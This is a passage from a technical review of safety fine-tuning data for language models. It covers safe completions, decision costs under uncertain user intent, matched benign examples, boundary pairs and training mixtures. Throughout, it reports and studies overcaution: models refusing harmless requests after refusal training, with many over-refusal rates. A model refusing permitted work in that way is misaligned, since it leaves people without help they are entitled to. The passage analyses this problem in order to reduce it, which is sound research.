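Multiplying the scores means that helpfulness cannot make up for a severe violation and that a bare refusal earns little. For the sister, the same instructions should get a safety score of 1 and a reward of 0.9, so the model should learn to help fully. This works only because the reward models take the prompt as input, so training on outputs still requires inferring the user's aim from context.

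Yuan and colleagues ran two comparisons on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four answers to each. The first compared two models that differed only in their safety training. Safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, safer than refusal training did. The two models were similarly safe on benign and malicious prompts overall, but the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit activity. The second compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training. GPT-5 Thinking's safety rate was 9 percentage points higher on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones, but the two models also differ in size, data and general ability.

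People who had not seen OpenAI's policy judged answers to another 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the answers safe after safe-completion training and 87% after refusal training. They found the safe-completion model more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model more helpful 30% of the time. The rest were ties.

The failures also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. One would expect this from a model that leaves out operational details, since its mistakes reveal less.

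The helpfulness results are harder to interpret. In the controlled comparison, helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than a point on a scale from 1 to 4. The scale gives a bare refusal 1 and safety education 2, so replacing refusals with explanations raises the score even if the user gets nothing they asked for. The averages also leave out unsafe answers, so the two models' scores come from different sets of answers. The paper doesn't report over-refusal as a separate rate, so its results are hard to compare with those of the experiments above.

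Partial help can also be the wrong choice. Under the policy Yuan and colleagues describe, the model should refuse a user who states a clear intent to do harm, such as a wish to blow up a building, even if the information would otherwise be general enough to allow. Someone who states such an aim is likely to use whatever help they get.

Small amounts of help can also add up to a harmful answer. In the former partner's conversation, one answer might name a kind of public record, the next might explain how to request it, and a third might help pick the right person from the results. Each is ordinary advice, but together they give the user her address. A grader that scores each answer separately could approve all three. Scoring the last answer together with the earlier ones would catch the problem. The training set would also need conversations in which the right response is to stop helping.

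### Unclear intent in OpenAI's current Model Spec

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises two changes that bear on implicit requests. Minimising harm now means both respecting firm boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. A new subsection explains how the model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to judge what a user intends. The cut-off contact and the sister's invitation are both evidence of this kind.

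*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new version of the spec with the old one. Under the guidance it describes, a model given an ambiguous request should try to cover the likely readings, and ask for clarification or offer safer alternatives as needed. This guidance is part of a discussion of following the spirit of an instruction, so it mainly concerns users whose wishes are unclear. It fits less well when one of the readings is harmful, because covering every reading would also help a user with harmful intent, such as a stalker.

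The Spec also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". This is a reason to describe the user's aim neutrally and to let a user who has been misread correct the mistake. Mowshowitz adds that the rules users and developers cannot override now put more emphasis on not exposing private personal information, which is presumably a reason not to find the former partner's address.

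Mowshowitz thinks the two versions of OpenAI's Model Spec are similar in philosophy and practice, and that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach much about difficult cases. Safety training data can have the same fault if every request it refuses comes from someone obviously malicious. The Spec also describes intended behaviour, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledges its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

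### Choosing a response when the aim is uncertain

A simple rule can help a developer decide which target to write. Imagine everyone who might send exactly this conversation, and let *p* be the share who would use a full answer to do harm. Let *H* be the extra harm that the answer would then cause, and *C* the cost of refusing someone with a legitimate purpose. If the only choices are to answer or refuse, the model should refuse when

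*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Suppose the harm is 30 times as bad as a wrong refusal, so *H* is 30 and *C* is 1. At *p* = 2%, the expected loss is 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 from answering and 0.98 × 1 = 0.98 from refusing, so the model should answer. At *p* = 5%, it is 1.5 from answering and 0.95 from refusing, so the model should refuse. The two are equal at *p* = 1/31, or about 3.2%. Few annotators could reliably tell 2% from 5%, so if the only options are full help and none, a small error in estimating *p* near that point can lead to the wrong choice.

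Partial help makes the choice less fragile. Say that a safe completion does a share *a* of the harm of a full answer, and leaves a legitimate user with a share *b* of the cost of a refusal. Its expected cost is

*p* × *a* × *H* + (1 − *p*) × *b* × *C*

With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.4, the costs are as follows. The values of *p* are invented:

| Conversation | *p* | Full answer | Partial help | Refusal | Lowest cost |
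|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sister who sent an invitation | 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.40 | 1.00 | Full answer |
| Former partner, lower estimate | 2% | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.98 | Partial help |
| Former partner, higher estimate | 5% | 1.50 | 0.53 | 0.95 | Partial help |
| "Help me stalk my ex" | 95% | 28.50 | 2.87 | 0.05 | Refusal |

Partial help is now the best choice whenever *p* is between about 1.5% and 17%, so an annotator unsure whether *p* is 2% or 5% would choose the same target. Under this rule, the sister also gets a full answer and the self-declared stalker gets a refusal, which a developer would want from any policy.

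However, partial help can have the lowest of the three costs only if *a* + *b* is less than 1. If general guidance gives a stalker 70% of what they need and leaves a legitimate user with 40% of the cost of a refusal, the sum is 1.1, so the model should either answer in full or refuse. Harm that accumulates over a conversation can also make refusal the better choice. If five partial answers raise *a* from 0.1 to 0.5 without helping legitimate users any further, partial help at *p* = 5% costs 0.75 + 0.38 = 1.13, while refusing costs 0.95.

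A clarifying question is useful if the reply changes *p* enough to change the decision. Suppose *p* starts at 5%, and 90% of legitimate users and half of the harmful ones give a credible reason. Among users who give one, *p* falls to 2.8%, and partial help is still best. Among those who don't, it rises to 21%, so the model should refuse. But if every harmful user can invent a credible reason, *p* among users who give one rises slightly, to 5.5%, and the model learns almost nothing from their replies.

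These numbers depend heavily on *H*, which nobody can measure precisely. A developer can set a rough value of *H* for each category in the policy and use it to choose the kind of response annotators should write, which is more practical than asking them to do the calculation for every request. If *H* differs by a factor of ten between two categories, the target responses should probably differ too, even if the requests look equally suspicious.

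## Adding benign requests that resemble the harmful ones

Well-written safe responses teach a model how to decline, but it also needs harmless requests to learn when to help. Harmful requests contain many harmless words and details, and a model fine-tuned only on harmful requests learns to associate those with refusal too. The usual remedy is to add matched benign examples, which are harmless requests that share the topic, wording or format of the harmful ones and are paired with helpful answers. These examples can greatly reduce over-refusal, but they usually also make the model comply with slightly more harmful requests.

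### How refusal examples cause over-refusal

A very simple model might give each phrase a weight and refuse a request when its weights add up to more than zero. Training it to refuse "Help me stalk my ex" raises the weights of "help me", "stalk" and "my ex" by 1 each, because nothing in the example indicates which phrase made the request harmful. The model now also refuses "Help me write to my ex", which contains two of those phrases.

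| Training so far | Score of "Help me stalk my ex" | Score of "Help me write to my ex" |
|---|---|---|
| The harmful request | 3 | 2 |
| The harmful request and an unrelated benign one | 3 | 2 |
| The harmful request and "Help me write to my ex", with a helpful answer | 1 | −1 |

A question about photosynthesis shares no phrases with either request, so training on it changes neither score. Training on the matched benign request lowers the weights of "help me" and "my ex" back to 0 and leaves "stalk" at 1. The model then answers the benign request and still refuses the harmful one, but by a smaller margin, which is one reason to expect it to comply with some more harmful requests.

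A language model's features are much less tidy than this, and they can include a request's format as well as its words. But the similarity *K* that Lu and colleagues measured works in much the same way. The higher *K* is for two requests, the more training the model to refuse one makes it likely to refuse the other.

Xue and colleagues call the harmless parts of a harmful request "refusal triggers". In one of their examples, a user wants help making a video in which actors pose as genuine customers, and the triggers include asking for help, creating a video and endorsing a product. The researchers extract triggers by having GPT-4o list the harmless events in a request and then rewrite the request, changing only what is needed to remove the harm. For example, a request about breaking into a locked filing cabinet to steal documents becomes one about opening the cabinet and retrieving the documents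 "legally and securely". If GPT-4o refuses to answer the rewritten request, the researchers run the extraction again.

They tested these rewritten requests on a version of Llama 3 8B modified to refuse very little. It refused 4% of them before safety fine-tuning and 100% after training on harmful requests alone. When benign examples had four times the weight of the harmful ones in training, it still refused 71%. GPT-4o also reworded the requests in three steps, each further from the original, and refusals fell to 45% at the last step. By then, the filing cabinet request was only about how to obtain documents safely from an office.

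Llama 2, trained by a slightly different method, showed a similar fall, from 67% to 32%. Part of that fall is due to the vaguer requests also sounding more innocent. Before any of this training, Llama 2 refused 22% of the original rewrites and only 3% of the vaguest ones. Llama 3 refused 4% and 2%, so its fall is better evidence that refusal spreads to requests that resemble the training ones.

### Making benign examples from the harmful ones

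If the harmless parts of harmful requests cause over-refusal, the rewritten requests should make good benign examples. Xue and colleagues paired 248 of them with helpful answers and compared them with about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. These are the results for the modified Llama 3 after SFT:

| Benign training data | Everyday requests refused (Koala) | Maths problems refused (GSM8K) | Harmless look-alikes refused (OR-Bench) | Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) |
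|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety fine-tuning | 5% | 0% | 17% | 86% |
| About 22,000 Alpaca examples | 57% | 96% | >99% | 1% |
| 248 matched examples | 21% | 1% | 59% | 8% |

The matched examples reduced over-refusal much more than a set almost 90 times as large, though harmful compliance rose slightly. Over-refusal was still far above its original level. The paper says the method brings refusals below that level, but this happened in only two of its 20 comparisons.

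The Alpaca result is suspiciously bad, because a model that has just trained on 22,000 ordinary questions with helpful answers shouldn't refuse 96% of school maths problems. Lu and colleagues also trained mostly on Alpaca, and their three models still answered between 34% and 72% of OR-Bench. Another training choice, such as the weight on the refusals, may have made Alpaca look worse than it is.

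A second comparison is more convincing because it doesn't depend on Alpaca. When Xue and colleagues replaced the matched examples with the reworded versions, refusals of everyday requests rose from 21% to 55% at the second step and 60% at the third, while harmful compliance fell from 8% to about 4%. Small changes in wording made a large difference. In the filing cabinet example, the second step does little more than drop the word "legally". If many of the benign examples contain words like "legally", the model may have learned to treat such words as a sign that it should help, which would be another surface cue.

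Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, chose which words to reuse by measuring how much each one affects a refusal. They mask one token *i* of a harmful request *x* and compare the probabilities of the *n* tokens *y*ₜ in a reference refusal:

*s*ᵢ = | (1/*n*) Σₜ [log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x* with *i* masked) − log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*)] |

GPT-4o then writes a harmless request containing the highest-scoring words, such as a question about how to defend against the attack in the original request. Adding these requests to the SFT data for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model reduced its average over-refusal on three tests from 48.7% to 28.0%. The share of harmful requests that the model handled safely also fell, from 90.2% to 85.9%.

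Benign requests built around randomly chosen words achieved part of the reduction in over-refusal, bringing it to 35.3%, but safe handling fell further, to 80.2%. Choosing words by score therefore helps, though the score can't separate a surface cue from the harm itself. Masking "stalk" in "Help me stalk my ex" would change the refusal a great deal, and it should, because that word states the harm. The method relies on GPT-4o to find a harmless use for whatever words it receives.

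Benign look-alikes seem to be less effective when they aren't derived from the harmful training requests. When Lu and colleagues added 250 harmless prompts from XSTest to their training data, Qwen 2.5 7B answered 53% of OR-Bench, up from 34%, but their other two models didn't improve on that benchmark. Even on XSTest, which the models had now trained on, the share answered rose by only 2 to 8 percentage points. The added prompts made up about 1% of the data, so more of them might have helped. The same prompts were much more useful in a separate stage before safety fine-tuning that taught the model to represent harmful and harmless requests differently. Qwen 2.5 7B then answered 71% of OR-Bench.

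None of these methods carries over directly to implicit requests. "How do I find out where she lives now?" contains no harmful phrase to delete and no alarming word to reuse, so a developer has to change the circumstance that makes the answer harmful.

### Keeping the requests that a model fails to refuse

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) studied a case where a model should refuse some requests on a topic and answer others. A civics tutor, for example, may need to refuse requests for political propaganda but still answer factual questions about the same election. They generated about 40,000 harmful political requests by breaking topics into subtopics and then specific points, and having a model write requests as different kinds of users. To get safe responses, they sent each request to Qwen3 8B, the model they planned to train, with an added instruction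 to refuse. They used the WildGuard classifier to check that it had refused.

With one attempt per request, 8,009 requests (19.88%) had no accepted refusal. In a separate build of the dataset, the researchers retried failures for up to four rounds, with a stronger instruction in the later rounds. Only 79 requests (0.20%) still had no accepted refusal.

Discarding the failures would probably remove many of the hardest cases, which is the drawback of filtering noted in the audit. The remaining requests would be those the model can already refuse with a reminder. Some of the 8,009 may have failed by chance or because WildGuard made a mistake, rather than because they were hard. López-Ávila and colleagues don't claim that the retries led to a better model.

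Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) provide more direct evidence on hard cases in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*. They took 5,000 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak and had Llama 3 8B answer each one 64 times. Three classifiers voted on whether each answer was harmful. For 2,388 requests, the model gave both safe and harmful answers, so its own safe answers could serve as training targets. The researchers trained the model on either the hardest half of these requests or a random half, with and without an equal number of benign look-alikes, which were long role-play prompts with a harmless aim.

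| Training data | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal, look-alikes | Over-refusal, plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Plain benign requests only | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Hardest half and look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random half and look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

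Training on plain benign requests had little effect on over-refusal, so the harmful examples, rather than fine-tuning in general, must have caused most of it. Adding benign requests that resemble the harmful ones removed a large part of the over-refusal, but never all of it.

It is less clear whether choosing harder harmful requests helps. When the training data included benign look-alikes, the hardest half of the harmful requests led to less harmful compliance than the random half, but the model refused look-alikes 19 points more often. The hard requests may therefore have made the model more cautious without making it better at telling harmful requests from benign ones. A 3-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Both halves used the same look-alikes, so hard requests might still work better with look-alikes matched to them.

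López-Ávila and colleagues also tried an easier repair, giving each failed request a general refusal borrowed from another request. This keeps the failed request in the dataset, but the borrowed refusal doesn't explain what was wrong with that request. The method works only for refusals, because a helpful answer has to fit its question.

### The cost of training on refusals alone

The first models in *Safety for Whom?* trained only on harmful political requests and refusals. After four passes through the data with retries, the results were:

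| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful political requests | 9.47% | 84.75% |
| Unsafe answers, average of three general tests | 26.26% | 0.14% |
| Over-refusal on XSTest | 2% | 74% |

After training on political propaganda, the model refused 185 of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest. A model that refuses so much will refuse most harmful requests too, so the first two rows aren't enough to conclude that the training made it safe in general. López-Ávila and colleagues say that they can't separate the general safety gain from the over-refusal.

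Over-refusal this high can be avoided. ThinkSafe, an earlier method that applies a similar procedure to the same model, using general harmful requests, reported over-refusal of 1.2% on XSTest. Its average rate of unsafe answers on the same three tests was about 5.6%.

To reduce over-refusal, López-Ávila and colleagues added about 5,000 general examples with helpful answers. They compared answers from an outside dataset with answers Qwen3 8B wrote itself. Over-refusal on XSTest was 15.2% with the outside answers and 5.2% with the model's own. In a version of the dataset with borrowed refusals, it fell from 25.2% to 4.4%. Harmful compliance rose modestly.

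One possible reason is that the training kept the model close to its original behaviour on the text of the benign answers. If the model wrote that text itself, this protects what it would actually write. But the researchers had also checked that the model's own answers weren't refusals, and hadn't checked the outside ones, so either difference could explain the result. The two sets of prompts also differed slightly. In other runs, changing only the random seed moved the XSTest figure by up to 8 points, so the 10-point drop is weaker evidence than the 21-point one.

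They also built 11,955 benign prompts of 18 types that only sound dangerous. These use terms such as "shoot" in competitive games, "morphine" in academic chemistry and "liquidate assets" in finance. Almost half of the prompts rely on figures of speech or words with two meanings. Adding these prompts sharply reduced over-refusal on XSTest. According to the paper's text, compliance with harmful requests fell, but according to a figure caption, it rose. A rise is more likely, because compliance was already close to zero without the benign prompts.

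### Boundary pairs

Prompts of this kind mainly teach a model that an alarming word can be harmless. They don't teach it which requests on a topic to refuse. López-Ávila and colleagues addressed this with boundary pairs, which are two requests on the same topic that differ in aim. Their generator takes a harmful request and writes two new ones about the same event or institution. One asks for facts, history or an explanation, which the model should provide, and the other asks for propaganda, targeted persuasion or something else that the policy forbids. The generator makes the new harmful request clearly harmful in 40% of cases and borderline in another 40%, and mixes the two styles in the rest.

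In one published pair, the benign request asks what role the Australian Border Force played in implementing a 2020 refugee policy. The harmful one asks the model to argue that the agency's enforcement of the policy was malicious and deserves condemnation. Generated pairs need to be checked for false premises as well as intent. Another benign request asks about the effects of a 2019 military coup in Pakistan, which never happened, so a good answer would have to correct the question.

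The researchers added 4,986 of the benign requests to the refusal data and tested the model on 1,539 other pairs:

| | Without the benign requests | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal on the benign side | 32.94% | 4.16% |
| Refusal on the harmful side | 91.88% | 87.72% |

The model answered 443 more of the benign requests, but it also stopped refusing 64 of the harmful ones. If both kinds were equally common in use, the trade would be good as long as a harmful answer was less than about seven times as bad as a wrong refusal. With ten benign requests for every harmful one, the limit would be about 70 times. The trade seems acceptable for political persuasion. It might not be for something like stalking, unless benign requests are much more common than harmful ones.

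The gain also appeared in a second model, with a slightly different version of the data. In Qwen3 8B, over-refusal on the benign side fell from 53.0% to 4.6%, and in a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 it fell from 82.0% to 28.7%. Refusal on the harmful side fell by 3 and 4 points, respectively. Both models had already been trained on the general benign examples, which had left Qwen3 8B's over-refusal on XSTest at 13%. A developer who tested only on XSTest would have missed that the model was refusing about half of the harmless political questions near the boundary. The boundary pairs fixed most of this without changing the XSTest score, so a training set probably needs both kinds of benign data.

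In the published pairs, the benign requests are questions that begin with "What", and the harmful ones are commands such as "Advocate" or "Write a compelling argument". This is a weakness for implicit requests because a model could separate the two groups by these words alone. The test pairs come from the same generator, so the low over-refusal may partly reflect that the model learned to answer factual questions. Harmless commands, such as a request for a compelling summary of a policy, are worth testing too.

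The evidence also covers only one topic, and the harmful aims are mostly explicit. WildGuard both filtered the training data and scored the refusals, so any mistakes it made could affect both. The versions of the dataset aren't perfectly matched, and the researchers hadn't finished checking the training and test requests for near-duplicates. The fall from 33% to 4% is too large for most of these problems to explain, but the size of the loss on harmful requests is less certain.

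### A boundary pair for the former partner

The former partner and the sister have served as a pair so far, but they would make a poor one for training. They differ in two ways, since one is an ex who cut off contact and the other is a relative who sent an invitation. A model could get both right by refusing to locate former partners and agreeing to locate sisters. A better pair changes only the fact that matters:

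| | Request | Target |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | "My ex moved away in March and stopped answering my messages. I'd like to talk to her again. How do I find out where she lives now?" | A safe completion that doesn't help find her address |
| **Benign** | "My ex moved away in March and invited me to her housewarming. I'd like to talk to her again. How do I find out where she lives now?" | "Check the invitation for an address, or reply and ask her." |

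The two requests have the same length, format and final question, and neither contains an alarming word. Both also mention an ex, so the word "ex" no longer predicts the label.

The pair creates a new problem because "stopped answering my messages" now appears only with a refusal. A model that learned this cue would refuse to help people who are upset about a breakup. A third request prevents this: "My ex moved away in March and stopped answering my messages. I'd like to talk to her again. How do I get over this?" It deserves a sympathetic and helpful answer. With all three requests in the training set, only the combination of lost contact and a question about her address justifies a refusal.

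The developer should then write more pairs with other relationships and other ways of showing that someone doesn't want contact. For example, a harmful request might involve a sister who cut off contact, and a benign one a friend who asked for a visit. The developer can check the pairs with the word-based classifier from the audit. If it can separate harmful from benign requests in pairs it wasn't trained on, the wording still reveals which requests are harmful.

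Pairs this similar may also be harder to learn from. The two requests probably have a high *K*, so training on one partly undoes the effect of training on the other, and the model may need many pairs before it learns the difference. None of these studies tested pairs in which a single circumstance decides whether the same question is harmful.

### When the text doesn't settle the aim

Some harmful and benign versions can't be told apart. "My ex has moved. How do I find out where she lives now?" could come from a stalker or from someone with court papers to serve. Including this request with both labels would only teach the model to refuse it some of the time, as with the bare question about her address.

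To find such cases, the developer can show annotators both versions without labels and ask which one is harmful. If at least 15 of 20 annotators choose correctly, the text probably contains a clue, since annotators who were guessing would do that well only about 2% of the time. If about half choose correctly, the text gives the model no basis for treating the two versions differently.

One solution is to add the missing fact, provided that real users would mention it. The person with court papers might well mention them. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps, using 398 requests that look harmful but have a harmless purpose. The 14 models they tested supplied between 10.5% and 37.6% of the information that the user legitimately needed, and between 25.1% and 72.1% when the request also stated its purpose. Stating the purpose made the answers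 of 12 models more harmful, by at most 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

All the users in that study were telling the truth, so it doesn't show what happens when a harmful user gives the same explanation. In the training data, a stated purpose should count as evidence, but it shouldn't be enough by itself to get a request answered. If a user asks for someone's address to serve court papers, the model should explain how the court serves documents, which would help an honest user without giving the address to a dishonest one.

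The other solution is to keep the unclear request and give it a single target response that suits both users. Yuan and colleagues instructed their intent classifier to use a grade for unclear requests, between definitely benign and definitely malicious. With a similar third label, annotators would not have to guess.

The target answer for this third group has to be more than a vague version of the full answer. Uppaal and colleagues sorted 20 models' answers to ambiguous requests by the kind of help they gave. Direct answers were unsafe 52% of the time, general answers that stayed on the original question 58%, and answers that first turned the request into a safer task 19%. The researchers didn't assign the kind of answer, so part of the gap may arise because some requests are easier to turn into something safe. The automatic grader also rated harm in ambiguous cases lower than people did,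 so the true rates could be higher.

For the question about the ex, a general answer might mention that public records often contain addresses. Even without details, that tells a stalker where to look. A safer answer would help the user get a message to her without revealing where she lives: "A mutual friend could pass on a message and let her decide whether to reply." With the advice about court papers added, this answer would serve most people with a harmless reason for asking. The request then goes into the training set with one target response, alongside the housewarming invitation and the unanswered messages, so the model is also trained on cases where the user's intent is unclear.

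## Setting the mixture and the training objective

Once the examples exist, the developer has to decide how many of each kind to train on and which loss to minimise. Both choices depend on the data. A proportion that works with one set of benign examples can fail with another, and some losses need the examples arranged in groups.

### The same formats for harmful and benign requests

If a presentation format appears only in harmful examples, a model can learn to refuse any request in that format. Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, try to prevent this with a recipe called WIFA, which puts harmful and benign requests into the same seven formats so that the format alone doesn't predict the label.

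| Examples | Source requests | Versions of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, formatted | 250 | 7 | 1,750 |
| Benign, formatted | 500 | 7 | 3,500 |
| Harmful, direct | 250 | 2 | 500 |
| All | 750 | | 5,750 |

In the main experiments, the harmful requests come from AdvBench and the benign ones from Alpaca. The target for each formatted example restates the plain request, then gives the answer the model gave to that request before training. That answer is a refusal for a harmful request and a helpful response for a benign one. The direct examples pair a harmful request with only a refusal.

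Unlike Intent-FT, the recipe doesn't need a stronger model to write the targets. Nobody has to label each formatted version either. But it does need a plain version of each request, as Intent-FT does, and the former partner's conversation has no plain version. The model must also already respond well to the plain version.

### What each part of the recipe contributes

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on the full set and on four reduced ones. They measured refusal on five altered versions of the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, and over-refusal on the 1,319 hardest harmless requests in OR-Bench.

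| Training data | Examples | SORRY-Bench refusal | OR-Bench over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 22.1% | 25.7% |
| Harmful only | 2,250 | 38.7% | 65.6% |
| Harmful and ordinary benign | 4,250 | 40.8% | 72.7% |
| Shared formats, no restated request | 5,750 | 43.6% | 76.0% |
| Restated request, no shared formats | 2,750 | 47.5% | 52.9% |
| Both (WIFA) | 5,750 | 63.6% | 69.7% |

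The model trained on the full recipe refuses far more harmful requests than those trained on any reduced version. However, it still over-refuses nearly three times as often as the original model, and using the same formats for harmful and benign examples did not lower that rate. This is probably because OR-Bench tests harmless requests that contain alarming words or topics, while the benign training examples were everyday questions in unusual formats. Those examples could not teach the model that a word like "shoot" can be harmless.

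Most of the gain in refusal also comes from one of the five altered sets, which accounts for 16 of the 20 points between the last row and the version without the restated request. On the other four sets, average refusal rose only from 50.7% to 55.5%. Scores on the set with the large gain depend heavily on the judge. The original model refused 10% of that set according to Qwen 2.5 72B, the main judge, and 98% according to GPT-4o.

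### Is more ordinary data enough?

A simpler approach is to mix a few refusals into a large amount of ordinary data. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a share of about 5% was often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of harmful prompts. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), safety data made up 1.6% of one of the fine-tuning sets for Beam, a language model. This small share doesn't show that adding a few refusals to ordinary data is enough, because the safety data also included harmless requests that look harmful, and the developers built it in rounds from prompts that made the current model answer harmfully or over-refuse.

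The best evidence for including general data comes from *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026), which reports six training runs of a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters. Every run used the same 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers, but the share of general data rose from 10% to 60% across the runs. Over-refusal fell from 11 of 34 harmless requests at 10% general data to 2 at 50%, then rose to 4 at 60%. The model refused all 16 harmful test requests with up to 30% general data, and 14 or 15 of them with more.

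These tests are too small to show which share is best, since the rise at 60% is only two requests. The fall from 11 to 2 is more convincing. The final model, trained with 48% general data, also did well on larger tests, refusing 97.2% of 218 harmful requests and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones.

In WIFA's comparison, over-refusal was 7 points higher when ordinary benign examples made up 47% of the data than when there were no benign examples. This result probably differs from Manacá's partly because Manacá's harmless test requests include everyday ones, while the OR-Bench set contains only requests that models tend to refuse. The training data also differed. Most of WIFA's harmful examples were in unusual formats and the ordinary benign ones weren't, so the format still predicted the label.

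Mixing in ordinary data seems to stop a model from refusing almost everything. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026), three models trained on refusals alone were refusing more than 80% of benign requests within 10 steps, and two more reached that level within 30. Adding helpful examples restored much of the difference in refusal rates between harmful and benign requests.

Training on ordinary benign requests does much less to prevent refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared gradients, the direction in which each training example moves the model's parameters. Gradients from ordinary benign requests had little in common with those from harmful requests, while gradients from harmless look-alikes had much more in common with them. This fits Xue and colleagues'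 finding that 248 matched examples did better than about 22,000 general ones.

General data also helps preserve the model's other abilities. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) combined 4,000 safety examples with between 4,000 and 20,000 general ones. More general data reduced the loss of general ability but also reduced the gain in safety.

### Choosing the proportions

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, tested the balance between harmful requests and look-alikes directly. They trained a Llama 3.1 8B model that had no earlier safety training on 2,400 examples each time. The results are averages over six sets of harmful requests and five of harmless ones:

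| Training data | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 harmful requests | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| 2,400 look-alikes | 27.4% | 18.1% |
| 1,200 of each | 4.4% | 27.7% |

Replacing half of the harmful requests with harmless look-alikes halved over-refusal and raised harmful compliance by about 2 points, which is a good tradeoff for most uses.

Li and colleagues chose 1,200 harmful requests and 1,200 harmless look-alikes after testing a grid of amounts. With harmful requests alone, unsafe answers fell from 2.75% to 1.00% as the number of requests rose from 600 to 1,000, but only to 0.70% at 1,800. With 1,200 harmful requests, over-refusal was 12.0% with no look-alikes, 4.0% with 600 and 1.4% with 1,200. The test requests for this grid came from the same sources as the training data, which probably explains why over-refusal was 1.4% there and 27.7% on outside tests. The grid therefore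 shows how many examples are enough for the kinds of request in the training data. A developer who needs the model to handle other kinds may need more varied examples.

The small set also did well against much larger ones. Training on all 262,000 WildJailbreak examples gave 10.8% harmful compliance and 28.5% over-refusal. The near-tie on over-refusal depends on one test, FalseReject, whose method inspired the look-alike generator. Without FalseReject, average over-refusal is 32.0% for the small set and 23.5% for WildJailbreak. On Qwen3.5 9B, the small set produced less over-refusal with or without that test. Li and colleagues tuned the training settings for the small set and used them for every dataset, which may have put the larger ones at a disadvantage.

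WIFA's proportions are harder to learn from. Wu and colleagues kept the 2,250 harmful examples and varied the number of benign ones:

| Benign examples per harmful one | SORRY-Bench refusal | OR-Bench over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40.8% | 75.0% |
| 0.5 | 47.1% | 49.1% |
| 1 | 48.3% | 64.1% |
| 1.5 | 60.3% | 67.1% |
| 1.56 (default) | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| 2 | 48.0% | 58.2% |

The curves are less smooth than we would expect if the proportion alone were responsible. Over-refusal rises by 15 points when the number of benign examples doubles from 0.5 to 1, and refusal falls by 16 points between 1.56 and 2. Some of this may be chance, because each row appears to be a single run, and changing only the random seed made a noticeable difference in the political-refusal experiments.

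The best proportion also varies between models. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* describes a separate search for it for each of its five models. López-Ávila and colleagues trained two models the same way for twelve passes, and one refused 83% of harmful political requests while the other refused 56%.

The stopping point of training can matter as much as the mixture. With one mixture in the Arabic study, the ALLaM model refused 39.9% of benign requests at checkpoint 50 and 19.5% at checkpoint 200, while still refusing more than 92% of harmful ones. Comparing two mixtures at a single arbitrary checkpoint could therefore lead to choosing the wrong one. The 2024 experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo had a related problem, since the share of refusals and the total amount of training changed together.

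Adding more safety data can make a model less safe if the data is poor. *DataRx* (2026) varied the share of safety examples mixed into training on school mathematics. Safety got worse as the share of examples from the BeaverTails dataset rose. A few examples from Aegis, another safety dataset, helped a great deal, but adding more sometimes increased harmful compliance again.

The percentage of refusals in a training set also depends on whether you count examples or tokens. Suppose a training set has 10 refusals of 20 tokens each for every 90 helpful answers of 300 tokens each. Refusals are then 10% of the examples but only 200 of 27,200 response tokens, or 0.7%. If the software averages the loss over tokens, refusals get less than a tenth of the weight that "10%" suggests. Longer refusals would raise that weight with the same number of examples.

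### Choosing examples from the model's own failures

A developer can also keep the proportions fixed and choose more useful examples. In *Self-Mined Hardness*, Gupta and colleagues ranked harmful requests by how many of the model's 64 sampled answers to each were harmful. Of the 5,000 requests, Llama 3 8B gave no harmful answers to 2,607 and only harmful answers to 5, which left 2,388 to choose from.

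Most of these requests were fairly easy. A request was in the harder half if the model failed on about 6 or more of the 64 attempts. In the easier half, 39% of the requests had produced only one harmful answer. Sampling fewer answers per request would have missed many of these, but the model probably has little left to learn from them.

For each alarming but benign request, the researchers sampled four answers, removed refusals with a classifier, and picked one of the remaining answers at random as the target. If all four were refusals, they dropped the request. The model refused 17.5% of the time, and the researchers kept 91% of the requests.

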